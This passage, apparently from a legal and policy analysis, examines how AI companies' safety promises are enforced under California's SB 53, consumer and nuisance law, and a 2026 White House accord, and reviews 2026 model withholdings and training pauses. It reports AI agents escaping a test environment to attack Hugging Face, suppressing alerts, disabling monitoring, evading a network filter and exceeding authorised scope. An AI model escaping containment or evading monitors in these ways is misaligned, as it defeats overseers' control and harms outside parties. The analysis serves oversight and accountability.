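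The low penalty weakens both this incentive and deterrence. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, or less than a day's sales. A company therefore risks little money by promising a lot or by breaking its word. Public proof that it broke its own safety rules may hurt it more than the penalty.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for the Act alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. One innocent reason is that a company may want to aim higher than the law requires and adjust those aims as it learns. But the duty to comply clearly covers only the framework that the Act requires. If a company breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the ban on misleading statements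 or on general consumer law.

Among the framework revisions that Zhu measured from the first months after the Act took effect, Anthropic and Microsoft weakened far more of their existing commitments than they strengthened, but Google DeepMind and Meta did the reverse. Anthropic attributed its changes mainly to competition and slow governments, and Microsoft cited European rules, so there is little sign that fear of Californian penalties drove either company.

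The duty to justify material changes might have more effect, because it directly addresses silent revision. Zhu found no public explanation of xAI's decision in June 2026 to drop the numerical limit on dishonesty. If that change was material and xAI justified it nowhere else, xAI missed the Act's 30-day deadline. However, the Act does not define "material", and a company initially decides whether its own edit qualifies.

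### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the Act took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars and that the dispute might become the first test of the Act.

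OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. For that level, its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had reached the High level without putting these safeguards in place.

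OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High ability in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

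OpenAI's reading makes some sense because the safeguards are meant to protect against a model that acts on its own in ways nobody asked for. A model that can write attack code but needs a person to direct each stage is mainly a tool for human hackers, and other safeguards in the framework deal with misuse.

The Midas Project has the better argument on the text. OpenAI attached the duty to the High level in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. It put several conditions into the same framework's clause about rivals, so it could have added one here. The duty's purpose does not clearly favour OpenAI either. The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and precautions against an unexpectedly independent model matter most when nobody can measure independence well. OpenAI also marketed GPT-5.3-Codex as an agent that could work through long programming tasks.

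OpenAI appealed to the purpose of its wording, which it had not put clearly in writing beforehand. In most disputes over letter and purpose, the company relies on the wording and its critics on the purpose. If courts readily accepted explanations like OpenAI's, a company could add a condition to any promise after the fact. Courts often read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them, and a similar rule would suit frameworks, which one company writes alone, but SB 53 contains no such rule. Under SB 53, a developer can correct bad wording by publishing a revised framework and justifying the change. OpenAI announced its interpretation publicly in the document that accompanied the model, but only when the duty was about to apply.

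*OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI subpoenaed its accuser, the Midas Project, during its 2025 litigation with Elon Musk. The company sought the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI staff. It also subpoenaed Encode, a group that had helped draft SB 53. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to uncover links to competitors, and he denied that it had opposed the bill. The subpoena gave the Midas Project a grievance against OpenAI, but readers could check the group's allegation against two documents the company had published.

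Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office is not known to have brought a case over the model. Without a court decision, it is unclear whether a company's reasonable but mistaken reading of its framework is a defence. The Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework.

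### Deception law and AI promises

A promise that SB 53 does not cover can still create legal risk if it misleads people. In 2023 some lawyers argued that if a company broke one of its commitments to the White House, the FTC could treat that as deception, because the companies had made those commitments publicly. On this argument, a company that told the public it tested its models and then released one untested would have deceived its customers, even if the pledge was not binding.

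The argument is sound, but few of the pledges are definite enough to support a lawsuit. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their cases, even with fixed yes-or-no questions. A judge would have similar trouble deciding whether a company had given "priority" to research on societal risks. Materiality would also be hard to prove for ordinary users, though a business buying an AI system might well care whether the developer had tested it for security.

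The FTC has had more success with claims about products. In 2025, for example, it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed it was 53 percent accurate on general text. Workado's claim was numerical, made to buyers, and disprovable by a test, a combination that is rare in safety promises.

In 2026 the FTC began an industry-wide investigation. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes it as coming after OpenAI's agents attacked another company that summer, and warns that such investigations can take years. An FTC official confirmed the investigation in September, although Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The investigation may produce documents but no case. Even if the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot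 impose a penalty for a first offence, as the Facebook case showed.

Deception law might also reach parts of the White House accord that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". A regulator would struggle to prove that controls were not robust, but could much more easily check whether a company had appointed the outside auditor that the accord also provides for. A company that falsely claimed to have appointed one would be making a false statement of fact, and it would not matter that the accord is voluntary. The FTC would have to be willing to sue over an accord that the president promoted, but Bonta could act under California law without waiting for the FTC.

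### The Hugging Face attack and the state's suit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened from Hugging Face.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

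The state makes two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It resembles the FTC's deception power, but it allows civil penalties for a first offence. The state says that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several kinds of assurance:

- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that it tested them in secure environments, or "sandboxes", strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside;
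- that it kept experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

The state contrasts these with OpenAI's alleged conduct. It says the company deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited an early October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

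A court could test some of these assurances more easily than others. "Constant oversight" is close to a statement of fact, and OpenAI's failure to notice an attack that lasted more than two days is strong evidence against it. "Robust" monitoring is a judgement, and OpenAI could say that its monitoring was robust by industry standards. The state would also have to show that the statements were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. OpenAI might reply that few people chose ChatGPT because of how the company ran its experiments.

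The other claim, public nuisance, does not depend on any promise. Under California law, a public nuisance is a harm or obstruction that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before, and in 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million after a long case over lead paint. Courts elsewhere have been warier. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to let the state use nuisance law against an opioid maker. If Bonta won only on nuisance, the ruling would hold OpenAI liable for dangerous testing but would not decide whether safety promises are enforceable.

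### Why not SB 53?

The complaint does not bring a separate claim under SB 53. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance, and neither the caption nor the introduction names SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. The allegation about internal policies would fit that approach if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

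The state has not explained its choice in public, but the older laws offer it several advantages.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | Breaking the company's own framework, making misleading statements about it or about catastrophic risk, or failing to report | Any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general, certain local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property |
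| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, for public prosecutors only |
| Other remedies | None in the clause on penalties | Injunctions and the return of money |

The Hugging Face attack also does not clearly qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state might have argued that the agents met that test, but OpenAI would have had many grounds to dispute this. The legislature wrote the definition before anyone had seen an incident like this one, which is the weakness of rules that Kaplow described.

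The smaller penalty per violation could add up to more money, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the combined maximum would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users once each, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Judges have discretion over the amount, but they sometimes count each communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

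The state is also asking the court to issue an injunction requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction matters most for future conduct, but the judge would have to choose between a broad standard that OpenAI would interpret first and a specific rule for technology that might be obsolete within a year.

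### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. In the complaint, his office says OpenAI answered with a little already public material, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The office accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about.

The state relies heavily on OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the dispute over documents is largely about which ones.

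OpenAI denies obstructing anyone. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, according to Myrow. The state points to an episode in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Pusateri also complained that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every leading developer had found in its own models. According to The Vanguard USA, he said OpenAI's steps since July included publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards.

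OpenAI can reasonably complain about fairness because other companies had similar problems. But that is not a defense against the claim that its assurances were misleading, which depends on what OpenAI said and did. It might help against the nuisance claim, where a court could ask whether any developer knows how to test such models safely. OpenAI's published reports are a better defense against the charge of secrecy, although OpenAI chose what to include in them.

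On 16 September, during the investigation, OpenAI made another voluntary promise. It published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the state shows that OpenAI later withheld incidents the framework covered, it could cite this promise as another misleading statement. OpenAI could answer that disclosing incidents to the public is different from giving internal records to an opponent in a lawsuit.

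The suit may also lead other developers to record fewer incidents and publish less, because much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own admissions. These include the count of 80, the disabled monitoring, and its description of the July attack as a "warning shot", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Subpoenas and required reports limit such withholding only if the authority can check that the information it receives is complete.

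Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could bring a court order for better monitoring and other safeguards, and a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery exposed Apple's reasons for its 27 percent commission. Here it would show outsiders, for the first time with a safety framework, when a company knew that its practice did not match its words. Myrow cautions that this may not happen if the parties settle before trial. Facebook did so in 2019, and the settlement released it from breaches the FTC had not yet found.

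### Other plaintiffs

Four days before Bonta sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same Unfair Competition Law. The four groups argue that the companies' warnings of danger were true, whereas Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances of safety were misleading. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives on the chance of catastrophe as evidence that the companies knew they could not control their systems.

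The law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations in 2023, holding that an association could sue if it had diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The groups cannot collect civil penalties and are asking for an injunction. But their suit names five companies, so a settlement with one would not end the case against the others.

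Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users rather than over its testing. Florida sued in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law and public nuisance, and the Florida Attorney General's Office wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. If the court agreed, Altman would lose the protection from personal liability that Facebook's executives kept in 2019. Fifteen states led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama served its own subpoena, but California was the first state to sue over it.

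### Washington's effort against state AI laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Supporters of a single national standard argue that 50 sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones, and that a large state like California would in effect regulate the whole country.

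An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 could be overridden only if Congress passed a law, a federal agency acted within powers Congress had already given it, or a court found the Act unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks, considered using its powers to override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in December 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The states do not oppose federal regulation itself. In September 2026 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate the largest AI models.

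SB 53 is more vulnerable because it applies only to AI developers. A federal ban worded like the House's would very probably block it. A company could also challenge the duty to publish a framework as a violation of free speech, although the companies had published frameworks voluntarily for years.

The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law apply to every business, and the House's ban made an exception for laws of that kind, so the attorney general's suit would probably survive a similar ban. The orders he wants are more vulnerable than his claims. Myrow suggests that an order to change how OpenAI builds and tests its models could also influence its rivals, and OpenAI could argue that such an order amounts to state regulation of AI. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring only that OpenAI's public statements be true, but OpenAI could then keep testing as before if it described its testing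 accurately.

The December order also directed the FTC to explain when its own ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. SB 53 does not regulate what models answer, so that argument hardly applies to it. If Congress removed state enforcement altogether, enforcing AI safety promises would fall mainly to the FTC, which has limited power to penalise a first offence.

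## The 2026 White House accord

While California was investigating OpenAI, the White House obtained a new voluntary commitment from OpenAI and its rivals. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Chief executives signed for most of them, including Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, while president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. All but xAI had made the 2023 pledges. The other 11 companies that made those pledges, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently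 disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, which probably explains why the accord mentions hacking so prominently.

### Four layers of control

The text fits on one page and bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. The signatories wrote that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of "controls and audits":

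1. **Internal controls** to monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** to ensure that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls operate as intended.
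4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee this work, receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord goes further than the 2023 pledges by making a board committee responsible for oversight and by explicitly covering models in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them.

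The accord does not define "frontier", so Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, could say that its own models are not at the frontier and that the four layers do not apply to it. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, noted that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are also undefined and that the accord proposes no way to measure them, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor. The accord also has no deadlines, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

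### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The accord's signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks and negotiates binding conditions with the companies involved, writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only near the end of the accord, where the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

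A court would probably treat "we believe each company should" as an opinion. A company can sincerely believe that it should hire an auditor and never hire one. The statement would be untrue only if the company did not hold the belief, and proving that would take internal documents like the ones that exposed Apple's reasons for its commission.

The accord's firmest verb is in the phrase "will meet regularly," which sets one of its easiest duties. Because this is a promise about conduct, a court could find that a company had broken it by never attending. But "regularly" could mean every month or once a year, and a company that attended every meeting and opposed every proposed standard would probably have kept the promise.

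But after calling the controls and audits critical, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A judge could reasonably take "this" to mean putting all four layers in place, which would make the statement a promise rather than an opinion. Zuckerberg described the accord the same way in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, writing that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits. Meta would therefore find it awkward to argue later that it had only expressed a belief.

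Even on that reading, the promise had no date and depended on the meaning of "robust". A court would also have to find that the companies meant to bind themselves legally, and Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" suggests they did not. The wording is more likely to matter in a deception case.

### The four-part test

By law, an agreement that CFIUS uses to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. This means that it must reduce the risk if the company keeps it, someone must be able to confirm that the company has done what it promised and keep checking, and breaking it must have consequences. The former official proposed the same test for the accord. The test is easiest to apply by imagining a company that wants to satisfy each layer with as little effort as possible.

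For the internal controls, such a company could run a few automated tests for hacking and biology when a model finishes training, repeat them occasionally, and call the system robust. The accord commits companies to implement controls to "ensure" that models do not hack. A single escape would not clearly breach this commitment, since the company could say that it had controls and that they had failed. Outsiders might learn of the failure only from the victim, as OpenAI itself did from Hugging Face.

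A company could set up the internal team with the least effort by renaming its existing safety staff. It could "empower" them to write reports but not to stop a training run, and place them under the manager whose project they are checking. An outsider could confirm that the team exists but would have trouble finding out whether anyone listens to it.

The company could choose and pay its own auditor, limit the contract to its written procedures and keep the report private. The phrase "operating as intended" also makes the audit easier to pass, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose it intends its monitoring system to review 1 percent of what its agents do, and the system does. An honest auditor could report that the control works, although nobody reviews the other 99 percent. Facebook's assessors had a similar problem checking a privacy program that Facebook had designed. Financial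 auditors at least compare a company's accounts with published accounting standards and give an opinion that shareholders can read.

A company could nominally meet the board committee commitment by adding one item to its existing audit committee's agenda and showing the directors some slides once a year. Meta has had a privacy committee of independent directors since its 2019 settlement, and Rohit Chopra objected then that it could not veto anything. The accord's committee must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, which is stronger on paper. The committee may also have more legal force than the accord's other layers, because shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. Such suits rarely succeed, but written warnings to a committee would be useful evidence in one.

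Overall, the accord does badly on the test. The layers could work at a company that took them seriously, but as the former official observes, the text does not change the commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities. Outsiders can verify that the team, the auditor and the committee exist, but not how good they are. The reports go to the board, so neither the public nor the government can monitor progress, and there is no penalty to enforce. A company could make the layers enforceable in California by writing them into the safety framework that state law requires, but the accord does not commit any company to do so.

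The test is hard for a voluntary agreement to pass. CFIUS can demand strict terms because the president can block an investment that threatens national security. AI companies do not need the president's permission to train a model, so the White House had less bargaining power. The former official still saw promising ideas in the document but thought it left others to create the conditions for a commitment that would pass the test.

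### The case for self-policing

Trump said the agreement would have "a tremendous self-policing aspect". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that the market will enforce the accord because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and a backlash from investors. It also argues that heavy regulation would stifle startups, slow investment and make AI tools more expensive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also called the framework "in many ways a positive step", although he thought it left other questions about governing frontier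 AI unanswered.

The claim about lawsuits has some support. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and customers cannot leave a company over weak controls they never see. The market argument would be much stronger if the companies had promised to publish their audits.

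Musk described the regular meetings between the companies as "generally grading each other's homework". Competitors are well qualified to spot a weak test, and each has a reason to expose the others. But they also share an interest in an easy standard, because they will have to meet the standard they help to write.

Zuckerberg said the layers should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the government to regulate all frontier AI companies in the United States, with transparency, third-party audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. The accord includes the outside auditor but leaves legislation for later.

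Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets out no consequences for breaches. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The phrase "operating as intended" supports both objections.

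The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of generative AI, summarized the accord as an agreement not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice, followed by "Trust us." This is unfair in one respect, since the signatories wrote that legislation may make sense. But Marcus was right that they had dropped the subject of pace. In mid-September Amodei had called for slower development until safeguards caught up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had publicly agreed with him.

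### The December deadlines

In October Trump announced a task force to follow up on the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America the world leader in AI. That is a different job from checking whether companies keep their promises. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force adopted its charter in mid-October.

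On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. The table is based on the White House statement as CNA quoted it.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | That it exists, if the company describes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The hiring, if the company or the auditor confirms it |
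| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The whole item, because an announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company says so, but not what it found |

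These dates address part of Weatherall's criticism, since companies now have definite deadlines to miss. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does so mostly by making lateness visible, since journalists would not need a leak to notice if five companies announced their process by New Year and one did not.

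The promises are modest. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the companies "must" have their board committees meet by the end of January, but the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" do so. A company whose committee first met in June could therefore say it had aimed for January.

The promise about internal controls is also weaker than it sounds. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement and shows that the companies agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". They have therefore promised a plan by 31 December, not working controls. The standards due in January could likewise describe controls that a company has yet to build.

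The White House also described the controls differently in December. In September the companies were to monitor their models' capabilities as well as their alignment, and to stop them from accessing systems in "unintended" ways. The December statement mentions only alignment, not capabilities, and refers to access in "unexpected" ways. A company whose agents have escaped several times might expect another escape without intending it, so the December wording might not cover it. The change may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but a company that wanted the easier duty could quote the later wording.

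The accord sets no deadline for the first audit. Companies can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined a model, and they have not promised to publish the auditor's findings.

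## Models withheld and training delayed in 2026

The deadlines in the White House accord required very little sacrifice from its signatories. Outside the accord, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up something of value in 2026 by holding back models and delaying training. These episodes are the best evidence that AI companies sometimes accept a loss for safety, and they came after the companies had weakened their written promises to do so. In February, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, the newsletter Transformer ran the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Six weeks later, Anthropic declined to put its strongest model on general sale.

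A company that voluntarily withholds a model or delays training can later reverse that decision. Four facts help in judging how far a company bound itself in each episode: whether a written commitment required the step, what the company gave up by taking it, who outside the company could confirm it, and what ended it.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and explained in the model's system card that it was keeping the model off general sale because its abilities had grown so much. It gave the model to selected organisations, which could use it only to look for security flaws in software. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, and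 criminals with the same model could have found them too.

No written commitment required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and the company wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy did require Anthropic, when releasing a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of failing to do this, on grounds of timing. If the accusation is right, Anthropic did not meet its policy's publication requirement, even though it was more cautious about the release than the policy required.

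Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, and they let Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others try a product they might later buy. Lost sales probably cost Anthropic more, but outsiders can only guess how much. Anyone could see that the model was not on general sale, and the partners could test whether it found flaws, but nobody outside the company could check its reasons for withholding the model.

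The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology, and limited Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic may have improved its filters enough in that time, or its April judgement may have been too pessimistic, but in either case the company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough.

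### Pauses after the summer's escapes

A model kept off the market can still do harm from inside the company, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its later account, *Path to Astra*, describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

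Anthropic disclosed a similar step two weeks after OpenAI did. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI paused work again in September, halting training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model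 did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The pauses are consistent with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards on dangerous models. But OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, cites the September pause as an example of the "consequential safety decisions" the company makes without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. This suggests that OpenAI used its judgement at the time rather than following a rule that required it to pause.

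OpenAI wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. It referred to the pause in the past tense but gave no end date, did not describe the safeguards it had found sufficient, and did not mention GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to resume only with better safeguards.

Outsiders cannot watch a training run. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A long halt might show up in that record as a flat stretch, though OpenAI would supply the numbers itself.

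Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that "pacing the frontier", the industry's phrase for slowing down, means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than imposing a fixed delay. On that view, a two-week pause could be long enough, but only someone who knows what the safety bar was can judge whether OpenAI met it.

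### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay did not follow an accident. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

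Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on later ones, so that people can examine the model first. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require the 14-day delay. Its promise to hold back development no longer applies in a close race, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". He described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to "formalize" them over time. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that its models met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up research, which may explain the timing of the delay.

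Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If the next model would add a tenth to that, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million in revenue. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's shares were up more than 10 percent that day, although they were recovering from a fall the week before.

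Outsiders have somewhat better means of confirming this delay than the earlier pauses. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could tell whether pretraining began in November. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic also became a listed company on 19 November, so shareholders could sue over a false statement about its training schedule.

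Anthropic expects the pause to end in January but will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. It also said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, yet Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Either this pause began later or it does not cover updates to existing models.

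### Why the companies held back

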